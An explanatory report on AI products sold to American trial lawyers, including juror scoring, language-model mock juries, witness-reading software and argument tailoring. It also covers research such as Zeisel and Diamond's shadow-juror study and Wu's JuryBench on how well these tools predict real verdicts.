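# AI in Jury Selection and Trial Persuasion: Where Advocacy Ends and Manipulation Begins

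## Jury trials, jury selection and the tools sold to trial lawyers

A jury is a group of ordinary citizens, usually twelve in a serious criminal case and sometimes as few as six in a civil one, who hear the evidence and decide which side has proved its case. Most of the world's jury trials take place in the United States. American lawyers have long tried to influence who sits on the jury, and they often rehearse their arguments before mock jurors. Companies now sell artificial intelligence for both purposes. Their programs predict how a prospective juror will lean, simulate a jury's reaction to a case, look for stress or dishonesty in a witness's face and voice, and compare versions of an argument to find the one most likely to win.

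### From summons to verdict

A federal court keeps a jury wheel, a pool of names taken mainly from voter lists. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, each county contributes names in proportion to its registered voters. The court picks names from the wheel at random and summons those people. On the day of trial they wait in an assembly room, where, according to the University of Houston Law Center, a judge has them swear to answer all questions truthfully and excuses some who are unable to serve.

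A group of them then goes to a courtroom for voir dire, the questioning of prospective jurors before a trial. In state courts, the lawyers usually ask the questions, and the process can take days. In federal courts, often only the judge asks questions, though lawyers may request particular ones. Learning about the jurors in other ways is more useful when lawyers can ask fewer questions.

Lawyers can remove a prospective juror in two ways. In a challenge for cause, the lawyer gives the judge a reason, such as bias or a personal interest in the case, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Each side can make unlimited challenges for cause, according to Miami County, Ohio's *A Look at the Trial Process*. A peremptory strike needs no reason, but each side has only a few (three in most federal civil cases, according to the practice guide *Trial Proceedings and Motions*). The law forbids strikes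 based on race, ethnicity or sex.

"Jury selection" is a slightly misleading name, because neither side can choose anybody. The Jenkins Law Library quotes a treatise by James Gobert and colleagues that calls voir dire a process of "de-selection", and *The Voir Dire and Jury Selection Setting* likewise describes the jury as whoever the parties and the court fail to remove. A lawyer with three strikes therefore has little use for software that precisely ranks everyone in the room, but does need it to be right about the worst three or four.

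After the clerk swears in the jurors, each side gives an opening statement, which outlines what it expects to prove and is not evidence. The party with the burden of proof, normally the prosecutor or the plaintiff (the person suing), speaks first and last. Witnesses answer questions from the side that called them (direct examination) and then from the opposing side (cross-examination), and the lawyers introduce documents and objects as exhibits. In closing arguments, each side tells the jury what it thinks the evidence shows. The judge instructs the jury on the law, before the closings in some courts and after them in others. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Handbook for Trial Jurors* explains that the jury decides the facts and the judge rules on the law.

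The jurors then deliberate in private. According to the 19th Judicial Circuit Court of Illinois' *Steps in a Jury Trial*, they may ask the judge questions but may not talk to any other outsider. A jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous, while many states accept a large majority in a civil case. If the jurors cannot agree, the jury is "hung" and the case may be retried. A jury that does agree usually announces its verdict without reasons, and American courts rarely let jurors testify afterwards about their deliberations. Lawyers therefore learn very little about why they won or lost, which explains much of the appeal of products that offer to tell them and also makes those products hard to check.

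### Before the trial

Well over 90 percent of civil cases end before trial, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The Trial and Appeal* (2015). The lawyers who settle those cases bargain over what a jury would probably have done, so a credible forecast of the verdict is worth money even if no jury hears the case.

Much of the preparation for trial consists of depositions, in which witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath outside the courtroom. A court reporter transcribes the testimony, and a camera often records it. Software marketed as able to read witnesses can then analyze the transcripts and video.

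Lawyers with enough money also hire trial consultants, many of them social scientists, who advise on which jurors to strike, which themes to stress and how to present witnesses. The practice is decades old. *Scientific Jury Selection* (Diamond, 1990) described consultants who surveyed the public by telephone about a crime to predict how jurors would react to the evidence. Diamond judged the method's success modest, though it made lawyers and their clients more confident.

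Consultants also run mock juries, recruiting people to hear a summary of the case and say how they would decide it. InfoTrack, a legal software company, puts the cost of a large mock trial at close to half a million dollars. The Texas Lawbook, a legal news outlet, reported on lawyers who put a case to as many as 2,000 people online, compared with the 12 or 20 in an ordinary mock jury or focus group. One of them, Brent Walker, said it was like playing poker knowing the cards in advance. Language models go further by replacing the recruits altogether. An article from the American Bar Association's Litigation Section (2026) contrasts the one or two mock trials a team might afford with dozens of cheap AI repetitions.

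### The adversary bargain

American trials follow the adversary system, in which each lawyer presents one side of the case as persuasively as the rules allow and has no duty to be balanced. The system allows this because an equally one-sided opponent will reply, a neutral judge presides, and the rules of evidence restrict what either lawyer can put before the jury. Those rules keep out irrelevant material, most second-hand reports (hearsay), and evidence whose power to prejudice the jury far outweighs its value as proof. A lawyer can object to an improper argument, and the judge can then tell the jury to disregard it or, if the damage is too great, declare a mistrial.

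Supporters of the adversarial system expect two motivated opponents to find more evidence and test it harder than a single official would. Jury selection works on the same principle. Neither side is trying to seat an impartial jury, but the hope is that one will remain after each side removes the potential jurors it thinks will favor the other.

The checks work best on what the other side can see. An opponent can answer a closing argument made in open court, but cannot challenge a juror score they never see, or know that the closing was the best of forty versions. Whether that matters is open to dispute, since lawyers have always kept their preparation private and the jury still hears the opponent's reply.

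The bargain also assumes opponents of roughly similar strength. Rabb (2026), in *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements*, interviewed Nick Kosiavelon, a Massachusetts lawyer who defends insurers, about a brain-injury trial in May. Kosiavelon said that within an hour of seeing the list of prospective jurors, his opponents from the national injury firm Morgan & Morgan had each person's social media posts, property records, education level and employment details on their laptops, while he had far less. This is one lawyer's account, in a trade publication for insurers, and the reporter could not reach Morgan & Morgan for comment. Lawyers also had unequal resources long before this software existed. InfoTrack argues that cheap programs will narrow the gap, because a two-person firm that could never have afforded a consultant can afford a subscription.

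### Who makes the rules for lawyers

Professional discipline also restrains lawyers. The American Bar Association writes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which cover such matters as honesty towards the court, fairness to opponents and contact with jurors. The Association is a private body, so its rules bind lawyers only once a state adopts them, usually through its highest court and often with changes. Lawyers must follow the version in force where they practise. The Association also issues formal opinions on what the Model Rules require, including one in 2025 on software in jury selection. Courts and disciplinary bodies often consult these opinions but need not follow them.

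In most states, an agency that answers to the state's highest court investigates complaints against lawyers, and in some the state bar does. Depending on the offence, a lawyer can be reprimanded, suspended or stripped of the licence to practise. A trial judge can separately punish misconduct in the courtroom. This system does not cover the companies that sell the tools unless they are law firms, so the lawyer who acts on a program's output is responsible for it.

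### What the sellers offer

The products do four jobs: scoring jurors, simulating juries, assessing emotion and truthfulness, and tailoring arguments. Some products overlap, and several companies bundle them.

A juror score is a number or rank that predicts how favourable a prospective juror will be to one side. Momus Analytics, a Miami company, sells such scores. ABA Journal's *AI tools can help litigators pick jurors* (2023) reports the company's claim that its algorithm can rank the best and worst jurors for a case and predict how each will affect the group's decision. The company also says it does not use age, country of origin, race, religion or sex. But Vice's *This company is using racially biased algorithms to select jurors* reports that the company's patent application linked Asian, Central American and South American descent to a greater likelihood of being a leader. Momus Analytics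 (2026) describes its product as a way to organise research on jurors and quantify "risk factors". Legaltech Hub's *Jury-X* profiles a rival service for plaintiffs whose software evaluates jurors' answers during voir dire and gives each juror a bias score.

Scoring prospective jurors is a bigger step than gathering information about them. Kroll sells AI-assisted background research on prospective jurors, and the platform described in Stanford CodeX's *JurorSearch* entry keeps questionnaires, notes, ratings and strikes in one place. Both can be useful without predicting how a juror will vote. Richard Gabriel, a trial consultant in Los Angeles, told the ABA Journal that AI was "wonderful for data gathering" and that his doubts began when a program turned the data into a rating. He said a job title may show that someone manages people, but not whether they have the personality to lead in the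 jury room.

Simulated juries use language models in place of the people recruited for a mock jury. The software instructs the models to judge the case as people with given backgrounds would. Courtroom, which launched publicly in June 2026, simulates both jurors and judges. Lawyers can use these simulations from the first day of preparation, according to Relativity (2026), a legal software company whose investment arm has backed the product. *Courtroom Emerges From Stealth With Pre-Seed Funding* (Chowdhry, 2026) repeats the company's claim of more than 90 percent accuracy. The announcement does not specify what that figure measures, and agreement with real verdicts would be a far stronger result than agreement with a mock jury.

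Software for detecting emotions and lies is aimed mainly at witnesses. Lexitas sells video analysis of depositions. In the company's example, the analysis shows that a witness becomes stressed when talking about a red car, and the lawyer can then press harder, back off or let the witness ramble. Some products also rate truthfulness, including TruthOrLie, which Bloomberg Government covered in *AI Can Tell if You're Lying, App Marketed to Lawyers Contends* (2025).

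Tailoring means fitting a message to what is known or inferred about its audience. Viewpoints.ai lets lawyers test openings, closings, witnesses and damages strategies on simulated jurors modelled on the local jury pool, according to Legaltech Hub's *Viewpoints.ai*. The company's sales page gives the example of a lawsuit against a bar with a mechanical bull, in which the customer's worst injury came from a later crash. In this illustration, which comes with the advice to "keep the better story", the defence's share of verdicts rises from 57 to 66 percent when the bar's lawyer opens the closing argument with the crash.

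ExposeIQ (2026) advertises a more personal version. Its JuryFit tool compares the lawyer's account of the case with 16 juror personality profiles, then builds a simulation from the profiles of the seated jurors. A lawyer can thus rehearse on imitations of the people who will hear the argument, which is not possible with a mock jury of strangers.

### How widely lawyers use them

There are good figures for lawyers' use of AI in general, but hardly any for jury tools. In the State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), 62 percent of lawyers reported using AI, up from 30 percent two years earlier, but the most common use was legal research. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) found that 70 percent of law firm lawyers used AI weekly. Trial preparation was among the growing uses, though lawyers still used AI mostly for routine work such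 as summarising documents.

The closest thing to a measure of jury tool use is U.S. Legal Support's *Trial Readiness 2026*, a survey of 2,011 people by a company that sells trial services. Of those surveyed, 41 percent had held a mock trial or focus group before a trial, and 18 percent had used predictive analytics. The 18 percent figure is at best a rough guide to the use of jury tools, because predictive analytics includes forecasts of case outcomes that have nothing to do with individual jurors, and because nearly two thirds of the respondents were legal assistants or paralegals, who may not know everything the trial team buys.

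Sellers' claims about their customers are no better supported. Courtroom reports clients among the AmLaw 100, a ranking of the largest American law firms by revenue, but its launch announcement names none. Background research on jurors seems to be the most established practice. Speakers at the American Bar Association's 2026 technology conference recommended two commercial databases for searching public records, Thomson Reuters Clear and TransUnion TLOxp, according to ABA Journal's *How trial lawyers can utilize tech to give them an edge* (2026).

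### Where lawyers have no peremptory strikes

Profiling jurors is most useful to lawyers who can remove them without giving a reason, which is called a peremptory strike. Parliament abolished these strikes in England and Wales through the Criminal Justice Act 1988. Canada abolished them in 2019, and a state Supreme Court order made Arizona the first American state to do so, effective January 2022. Lawyers in these places can still challenge a juror for cause, so finding a prejudiced post remains useful, but a score alone loses most of its usefulness because a judge will not excuse jurors merely because a program ranked them low.

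Abolition does not limit simulated juries, witness reading or tailored arguments where juries still sit. Juries rarely sit in civil cases in England, where some lawyers profile the judge instead. Law Gazette reported that 24 of 138 London litigators surveyed used AI to do this.

Each of these products therefore raises two questions. The first is whether its scores, simulated verdicts or readings of a witness match what real people do. The second is whether a lawyer's use of it is legitimate in a system that expects lawyers to persuade and relies on the other side to answer them. A tool can fail on either count alone. An inaccurate score may keep a citizen off a jury for no good reason, and a tool that correctly identifies a juror's weak points may help a lawyer get around that juror's judgement.

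## Juror profiling: how jurors are scored and how well the scores predict verdicts

To score jurors, a consultant usually starts by surveying residents of the area from which the court draws its jurors, looking for traits that go with favouring one side. Once the lawyers know which prospective jurors have come to court, software looks for the same traits in them and ranks them.

### From the survey to the strike list

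Survey respondents read or watch a short account of the case, say how they would decide it, and answer questions about their background and their attitudes to the case and the legal system. Magna Legal Services, a trial consulting company, shows respondents a summary of the evidence and asks for a likely verdict and damages, according to ABA Journal. The answers go into a table with one row per respondent, listing that person's traits and preferred verdict.

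A program then searches the table for patterns. Jurypicks, a California startup, gives the example of a worker who sues over being fired. Its software would check how often people with a degree, or people who own a business, support each side, and then do the same for combinations of traits. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for such problems, gives each trait a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a person and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a person with neither of two traits is equally likely to favour either side, that owning a business doubles the odds of favouring the employer, and that having once been fired halves them. A business owner who has never been fired then has a 67 percent chance of favouring the employer, and one who has been fired has a 50 percent chance. Two people with the same recorded traits get the same score, even if they differ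 in other ways.

The program also needs to know the traits of the prospective jurors. Some come from a written questionnaire or answers during voir dire, and others from public records and social media. AI has changed this step the most. Bots copy text from websites and social media accounts, and language software picks out what seems relevant, so a post complaining about greedy plaintiffs might count as a sign that the juror favours the defence. Daniel Wolfe of Magna told ABA Journal that consultants usually get the list of jurors only on the day of trial. They therefore have to work quickly, with little time to catch a sarcastic post or a record that belongs to somebody else with the same name.

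A developer can also skip the survey and ask a language model how a juror would vote. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tried this with 500 invented criminal cases and twelve invented jurors, whose politics ranged from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). One juror was a 28-year-old law firm assistant in Chicago who had attended Black Lives Matter protests. Each of 20 models received a juror's profile and a case, then chose a charge or "not guilty" and gave brief reasons. An expert had rated every charge for severity from 0 to 15, so a developer could score each juror by the average severity of their verdicts.

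The simulated jurors' politics strongly affected the verdicts, but the choice of model also mattered. When Wu added a statement by the defendant, the jurors became about 0.5 points more lenient on average with Gemini 3 Flash and about 0.6 points harsher with Qwen3. Two programs built on different models could therefore rank the same jurors differently. Neither ranking would be based on data from local residents, as a survey-based score is.

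How the lawyer uses the ranking depends on the court's procedure. *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict* (Zeisel and Diamond, 1978) describes courts where each side crosses names off a complete list, and others where lawyers strike people from the jury box and someone new takes each empty seat. A lawyer with a complete list can strike the worst names, but when struck jurors are replaced, a lawyer may keep a mildly hostile one because the next person could be worse, so the scores of the people still waiting also matter.

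### Profiling a group and profiling a person

Some juror research surveys a population without scoring individual jurors. The law firm Orrick (2026) surveyed more than 1,100 Americans eligible for jury service and compared their answers with local and historical data. Such a survey estimates how common a view is, which can help a lawyer decide whether to settle, what to ask in voir dire or where to hold the trial. MPR's *Jay Schulman and Richard Christie on Wounded Knee trial jury selection* (1974), a radio interview with two social scientists who advised the defence of American Indian Movement leaders, attributes the trial's move from South Dakota to St. Paul to the widespread prejudice against Native Americans that a statewide defence survey had found.

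A juror score applies the group's pattern to a named person, which is much harder. If a survey finds that 60 percent of local business owners favour the employer, we still can't tell from it whether the one in the jury box does. The person's own answers and posts may help. But Richard Gabriel, the Los Angeles trial consultant, told ABA Journal that social media research could "absolutely not" predict what a juror would do, because people post about how they would like to appear. Gabriel sells human judgement, so he has an interest in that answer, but his objection is reasonable. Someone who posts angrily about lawsuits may still follow the evidence closely in court.

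### The Harrisburg Seven

The best-known early use of these methods was in the 1972 trial of the Harrisburg Seven, a group of Vietnam War opponents. The government accused them of conspiring to blow up heating tunnels in Washington, among other charges, and chose to try them in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, a conservative city. Jay Schulman, a sociologist and anti-war activist, offered to help the defence.

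According to Coughlan's *The (Im)Partial Jury* (2019), Schulman's team in the Harrisburg case interviewed 840 local people by telephone and 252 of them again in person, asking about religion, education, reading habits, government and resistance to war. They then rated each prospective juror from one to five, and the defence tried to remove those rated five. The early surveys had suggested an 80 percent chance that a randomly chosen jury would convict, but the actual jury could not agree on any of the most serious charges. Schulman and his colleagues described their method in *Recipe for a Jury*, published in *Psychology Today* in 1973, and an industry grew up around it. Harrisburg was probably not the first attempt, since Fukurai, Butler and Krooth list an earlier case, the 1968 trial of the Black Panther Huey Newton.

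We can learn little from the Harrisburg result about whether the method worked, because nobody knows what a jury chosen in the ordinary way would have decided on the same evidence. The 80 percent estimate came from people who had not sat through the trial, and a weak prosecution case could have divided almost any jury. Zeisel and Diamond also point out that one of the jurors who held out for conviction was the mother of four conscientious objectors. Her background made her look ideal for the defence, which had left her on the jury.

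Later success stories have the same weakness. Before O.J. Simpson's murder trial, the defence's consultant, Jo-Ellan Dimitrius, advised on the ideal juror. The prosecutor doubted similar findings from her own consultant and dismissed him after two days of jury selection. The jury acquitted Simpson. Coughlan reports that Dimitrius was the first person thanked at the victory news conference, but acknowledges that many other things could explain the verdict.

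### When the struck jurors stayed to watch

Judging a strike properly requires knowing how the removed juror would have voted. To find out, Zeisel and Diamond studied twelve criminal trials before three federal judges in northern Illinois. They asked the people whom lawyers had struck to stay and watch from the front row of the public seats, and almost 90 percent of those invited agreed. These "shadow jurors" heard the evidence, left the courtroom whenever the real jury did, and cast secret ballots at the end.

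The researchers then identified the jury that would have sat in each trial without peremptory strikes, which was the first twelve people called whom the judge had not removed for cause. They estimated how these jurors would have voted on their first ballot, using the shadow jurors' ballots and interviews with the real jurors. Finally, they converted the vote into a likely verdict using data from 225 earlier criminal trials, in which the side that led on the first ballot had nearly always won.

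The strikes made little difference in seven of the twelve trials, but in the other five they lowered the chance of conviction by between 13 and 72 percentage points. The largest drop came in the trial of a politician accused of extortion and tax evasion, whose chance of conviction fell from 84 percent to 12 percent. The real jury acquitted him, and the judge, who would have convicted, called the verdict "without merit".

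Lawyers were nonetheless poor at spotting hostile jurors. Zeisel and Diamond rated each side's strikes from −100 (worst possible) to +100 (best possible), where zero meant the strikes left the balance of opinion in the pool unchanged. Prosecutors averaged −0.5, about what random strikes would have scored. Defence lawyers averaged +17. Individual scores ranged from −62 to +62, and Zeisel and Diamond could not tell how much of that spread was due to skill rather than luck. The large shifts in three of the trials came when one side chose much better than the other.

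The lawyers had little information about the jurors, because the judges asked the questions and the answers mostly covered addresses, jobs, households and any connection to the case. Software that supplied more information might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

The experiment was also limited because its twelve trials were not a random sample, and in two of them the researchers had to guess the real jury's first vote. The shadow jurors knew that their votes would not affect the defendant, which could have changed how they voted. In a separate group, drawn from prospective jurors who had watched voir dire without being questioned individually, 80 percent voted to convict, compared with 64 percent of the real and struck jurors combined. However, the struck jurors voted guilty about as often as the real ones (66 percent compared with 61 percent), which persuaded Zeisel and Diamond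 that watching from the public seats had not distorted the struck jurors' votes. The experiment is still good evidence that strikes sometimes decide a trial, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

### Traits, politics and attitudes

Jurors' traits have some effect on jury decisions. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, about two thirds of which used mock juries. The factors it listed as having consistent effects included the strength of the evidence, the distribution of jurors' attitudes, how authoritarian or dogmatic jurors were, and how demographically similar they were to the defendant. The list did not include jurors' age, education or occupation as predictors in their own right.

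Researchers have since isolated the effect of traits better by studying courts where chance decides who might serve. In two Florida counties, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson found that verdicts changed with the race and age of the people in that day's jury pool. They then studied politics in Sweden, where three lay judges nominated by political parties sit with a professional judge in serious criminal cases. The court in Gothenburg assigned lay judges to cases essentially at random. *Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2015) covers more than 950 cases there from 2009 to 2012.

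A lay judge from the far-right Swedish Democrats made no difference to the overall conviction rate, but raised the share of charges ending in conviction by 17 percentage points when the defendant had an Arabic-sounding name. A lay judge from the far-left, feminist Vänster party raised that share by 14 points when a victim was female. A model that used only each party's general stance on crime would have missed both effects, and might have predicted that Vänster members would convict less often.

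These effects are probably larger than an American lawyer should expect. The Swedish lay judges were nominated by political parties, so their party was a better guide to their views than an ordinary voter's registration would be. Each also had one of four votes, rather than one of twelve.

American figures are smaller. Foresta (2025), in *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, used day-to-day variation in North Carolina's jury pools and found that one more political independent in the pool lowered the conviction rate by 2.85 percentage points, while adding a Democrat had no statistically significant effect. Yet lawyers removed Democrats more often, by 3.7 percentage points, with no clear difference for independents. Lawyers therefore do not seem to have based their strikes on the trait that mattered most for the verdict. In an earlier version of the study, *Beyond reasonable doubt*, Foresta (2022) traced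 the effect mainly to independent men and found it stronger when the defendant was Black.

How well a trait predicts verdicts can also change over time. *Predicting Jurors Verdict Leanings in the Trump Era* (2025), by trial consultants at Courtroom Sciences, reports that party made little difference in their data from the 1990s and early 2000s. It argues that jurors' politics can now predict which way they lean in civil cases, but warns that a lawyer who relies on politics too heavily could lose the case. A score built on verdicts from twenty years ago might therefore give party too little weight. A score built today might still give it too much in a trial that has little to do with politics, such as one about a defective roof.

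Attitudes tied to the case should predict verdicts better than demographics do. A person's age or job affects the verdict mostly through what that person believes, and inferring the belief from the trait adds error. Suppose a trait predicts a relevant attitude correctly 70 percent of the time, and the attitude predicts the vote correctly 70 percent of the time. If the trait affects the vote only through the attitude, it will match the vote just 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7, plus 0.3 × 0.3 for the cases where two errors cancel out). Asking about the attitude directly would be 70 percent accurate.

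The Swedish study offers some support for this reasoning, because feminist views seem to have mattered more than party affiliation. The Vänster effect was clear only when the party's lay judges were over 50, and surveys suggest that older Vänster supporters hold stronger feminist views than younger ones.

Jurors' attitudes are harder to collect than facts such as their jobs, addresses and voting records. A judge may not allow questions about attitudes, and a prospective juror may give a guarded answer. Software may rely on jobs, addresses and voting records simply because they are easy to find, and some of them are proxies for race.

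### Tests of AI scores

The closest tests of AI juror scores do not compare them with real jurors' votes. InfoTrack cites one published in May 2026 in *For The Defense*, a magazine for defence lawyers, in which a simulated jury and a human mock jury reached the same verdict on the same case. One match is weak evidence, since two coin tosses would match half the time. Wu compared simulated jurors with published research and found similar broad patterns. For example, the simulated jurors' verdicts usually stayed the same after the defendant's statement, much as real jurors tend to stick with an early impression. These similarities do not show that a model can predict which of two real people will vote to convict.

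InfoTrack, which sells legal software, describes the link between measurable traits and verdicts as "weak and noisy" and advises lawyers to treat verdict prediction as unproven. It also reports Momus Analytics' claim that lawyers have used its scoring in more than 200 trials, but that figure doesn't measure how accurately the scores predict verdicts.

A seller's own records would not be enough to show how well the scores predict verdicts, even if they included every juror's vote. Lawyers use the scores to strike the people rated worst, so the records contain no votes from many of the people with the most extreme scores. A fair test would record the scores before trial, have the struck jurors watch the trial and vote, as in Zeisel and Diamond's study, and compare the scores with everyone's first vote. It would also compare the software with the lawyer's own ranking, since a lawyer without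 the score would still strike jurors.

### What a small advantage is worth

Suppose half of 40 prospective jurors are hostile, meaning that they would vote against the lawyer's client on the first ballot. The lawyer's score classifies 60 percent of each half correctly, so it flags 12 of the 20 hostile jurors and wrongly flags 8 of the other 20. If the lawyer strikes six flagged people at random, an average of 3.6 will be hostile, compared with 3.0 if the lawyer strikes six people at random from all 40.

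The effect on the jury depends on how the court draws jurors from the remaining 34 people and whom the other side strikes. The results below assume that the court draws twelve at random and the other side makes no strikes.

| Accuracy of the score | Hostile people removed by six strikes | Hostile jurors among the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent (chance) | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 60 percent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
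| 70 percent | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 80 percent | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 100 percent | 6.0 | 4.9 |

The 60 percent score reduces the number of hostile jurors on the final twelve by about 0.2. Even a perfect score would reduce it by only about one, because six strikes remove only a small part of a pool of 40. The gain is larger when the lawyers strike from a smaller group. If they strike six people from a group of 18, leaving exactly twelve, the 60 percent score reduces the number of hostile jurors by the full 0.6.

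These are averages, and a single trial can go very differently. About 45 percent of the time, six strikes guided by the score would remove three or fewer hostile people, which is no better than random strikes do on average. The score would rate +20 on Zeisel and Diamond's scale, close to the +17 that defence lawyers averaged without software. A lawyer who already chooses that well would gain little by following the score, though combining it with the lawyer's own judgment might help if the two make different mistakes.

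A ranking could do better than this if it is most reliable at the extremes. The example treats all flagged jurors alike, but a lawyer with six strikes would use them on the six jurors with the worst scores. If the program is right about 80 percent of those six, the strikes remove an average of 4.8 hostile jurors, even if the program is little better than chance on everyone else.

Hostile jurors are also harder to find when there are few of them. If only 4 of the 40 are hostile, a score that is right 60 percent of the time flags an average of 2.4 of them, along with 14.4 other people. Six strikes from that list remove, on average, fewer than one hostile juror and more than five people who would not have voted against the client.

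Small gains matter most when the jury is evenly divided. Zeisel and Diamond estimate that a jury convicts 42 percent of the time when six of its twelve members vote guilty on the first ballot, and 23 percent of the time when five do. One vote changes the chance of conviction by about 19 percentage points, so a gain of 0.2 of a juror would change it by roughly four points and a gain of 0.6 by roughly eleven. When ten jurors already favour conviction, the jury convicts about 95 percent of the time, and a gain of a fraction of a juror makes almost no difference.

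The advantage shrinks if the other side has a similar tool. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009), an analysis of 277 civil trials, found that each side's strikes followed a racial and ethnic pattern, but the two patterns cancelled out and left the overall makeup of the jury unchanged. Two equally good scores could cancel out in a similar way, since each lawyer would remove the jurors the other most wanted to keep. A score helps a lawyer most in a close case where the opponent has no similar tool.

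A gain of four points is almost impossible to notice from experience. To detect it by the usual statistical standards, a law firm would need to compare about 2,400 trials in which it used the score with as many in which it did not. Even 200 trials would be far too few to show whether the score worked.

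## Simulated jurors: what an AI mock jury can and cannot tell a lawyer

A simulated jury is easier to check than a juror score because a lawyer can present the same case to real people and compare the answers. Several researchers have done this, mostly with short written cases.

### How the software builds a jury

The software starts with personas, short written descriptions of invented jurors. A persona usually gives the juror's age, sex, job, education and politics, and may add some life history. The developer also prepares a case file, which can include a summary of the evidence, draft opening and closing arguments and, in some products, video of a witness.

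The program sends a language model each persona in turn, along with the case file, and counts the verdicts. Some products then simulate deliberation by showing the jurors one another's arguments and asking them to vote again.

Personas can be unrealistic when the model invents them freely. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, asked three models for panels resembling a federal jury pool. One juror was a 102-year-old who worked part-time as a marine biologist and part-time as a DJ. Another was the main character of the sitcom *The Office*, a paper company manager from Scranton, Pennsylvania. Steering the models with census and employment figures made the panels more plausible, but the invented people still tended to hold stereotypical opinions.

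### Cost, speed and confidentiality

Reeves and Yeykelis (2026), in *The Future of Litigation Research*, estimate that an AI mock jury takes about a hundredth of the time of a human one and costs about a tenth as much. That makes it practical to test many versions of a case.

Repeated testing can make a closing argument look better than it is. Viewpoints shows a rise from 57 to 66 percent for a reordered closing argument. If each figure came from a separate panel of 100 simulated jurors, a gap that large would appear about one time in five even if the two closings were equally good. If a lawyer tried ten equally good closings and kept the one with the highest score, that score would on average be seven or eight points too high. Larger panels shrink this kind of error, and simulated jurors are cheap enough to run by the thousand, but a larger panel doesn't correct a mistake that the model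 makes every time.

An AI mock jury replaces one confidentiality risk with another. Human mock jurors usually sign a promise of secrecy, but each of them still learns the lawyer's strategy. A simulation has no human jurors, but the case file goes to the company that sells the simulation and often to the company that runs the language model. The Model Rules require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to protect client information, so a lawyer needs to know whether either company keeps the file or trains its models on it.

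### What happened when the defendant spoke

Wu's JuryBench study mainly tested whether a defendant's statement to the jury changes the verdict. GPT-5.4 wrote the 500 cases so that they could reasonably go either way, and a practising lawyer reviewed them and sent 67 back to be rewritten. Each case had two alternative defendants with the same evidence against them. One fitted a common stereotype, such as a poor Black woman, and the other went against it, such as a rich and educated Black woman. GPT-5.4 also wrote each defendant a statement of about 15 sentences, which might explain the act, appeal to the jurors' sympathy or express remorse.

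Each of the 20 models simulated all twelve jurors, who judged both defendants with and without the statement. That design should produce 480,000 decisions. Wu reports 432,000, the number expected from 18 models, but gives results for all 20, so either the total is wrong or some decisions are missing.

The share of verdicts that stayed the same ranged from 68 percent with Kimi K2.5 to 86 percent with GPT-4o Mini. When the statement changed a verdict, it made the verdict harsher more often than lighter, and average severity rose in 15 models and fell in five. The averages moved by less than 0.6 points on the 15-point scale because only a minority of verdicts changed. With Claude Opus 4.6, for example, 8 percent of verdicts became lighter and 14 percent became harsher.

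Wu then looked for what made a statement effective. The lawyer had rated each one from 1 to 5 for emotional force and for remorse. GPT-5.4 had scored how much each defendant's background would appeal to conservative or liberal jurors, from −5 to +5, and an expert trained in sociology had corrected 51 of those scores. Multiplying a defendant's score by a juror's own political score gives a measure of fit. For a defendant at +4, a juror at +3 has a fit of 12 and a juror at −3 has a fit of −12.

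Whether the defendant's background suited the juror's politics mattered more than emotion or remorse. In most models, a statement helped more when the two matched, and no model showed a statistically significant effect in the other direction. Emotion helped in a modest majority of models, and remorse in fewer. In a second analysis, emotion or remorse alone could backfire, while the two together were associated with lighter verdicts, though this was statistically significant in only eight models.

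The result for fit may be partly circular. A language model wrote the jurors and defendants and scored which backgrounds would appeal to which jurors, and other language models then simulated the jurors' responses. The models may share the same stereotypes about who sympathises with whom.

A small human comparison could not settle this. Wu asked twelve Americans without legal training to judge 25 of the cases, first without the statement and then with it. Nearly all described their politics as close to the centre, so Wu dropped fit from the analysis. The participants kept the same verdict 70 percent of the time, about as often as the models did, and on average they too became slightly harsher. Verdicts tended to be lighter after emotional statements and harsher after remorseful ones, mostly because participants took remorse as a sign of guilt.

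The table shows how the statement changed average severity for these people and for seven of the models. A positive number means the statement made verdicts harsher.

| Who judged | All 500 cases | The 25 cases that people also judged |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve people | not tested | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.55 | −0.50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | −0.31 | +0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.05 | +0.58 |
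| GPT-5.5 | +0.11 | +0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.39 | +0.87 |
| Qwen3 | +0.59 | +0.92 |

When a defence lawyer uses a simulation to decide whether a client should testify, the advice can depend on the model. On average, the results from Gemini 3 Flash support testifying, while those from Claude Opus 4.6 support not testifying. The results from GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.5 also conflict, though both models come from the same company, so a seller that switched to a newer model could reverse its advice without any change in the case. Grok-4.3's results matched the people's on the 25 cases, but its average across all 500 supported the opposite choice. Choosing the model that best matched a few human verdicts might therefore not help with the next case.

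JuryBench also leaves out much of a trial. Its jurors read one prepared statement with no cross-examination, never saw the defendant's face or heard a voice, and decided alone. The cases were all criminal, whereas sellers often demonstrate their products on civil suits, where jurors must also set damages.

### One live match in Nashville

On 26 March 2026, a seminar for defence lawyers in Nashville ran a human mock jury alongside a simulated one. Lawyers and an actor presented an invented lawsuit similar to the mechanical-bull example from Viewpoints. In this case, the bar had also served the drunk driver who later hit the vehicle carrying the injured customer. Local people deliberated on closed-circuit television while the software presented the same material to 100 simulated jurors.

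InfoTrack cites only this one match. Reeves and Yeykelis reported it in the magazine of DRI, the lawyers' association that held the seminar, and Yeykelis runs the company that supplied the simulation. The human jurors voted 7 to 4 for the defence, and the simulation's most common result was 7 to 5 for the same side. Neither split would be enough for a verdict in an ordinary civil trial, so the two juries agreed only on which side was slightly ahead.

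If forced to make an award, the human jurors would have given a little over $50,000 and the simulated jurors $200,000. An insurer deciding whether to settle for $100,000 would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two figures.

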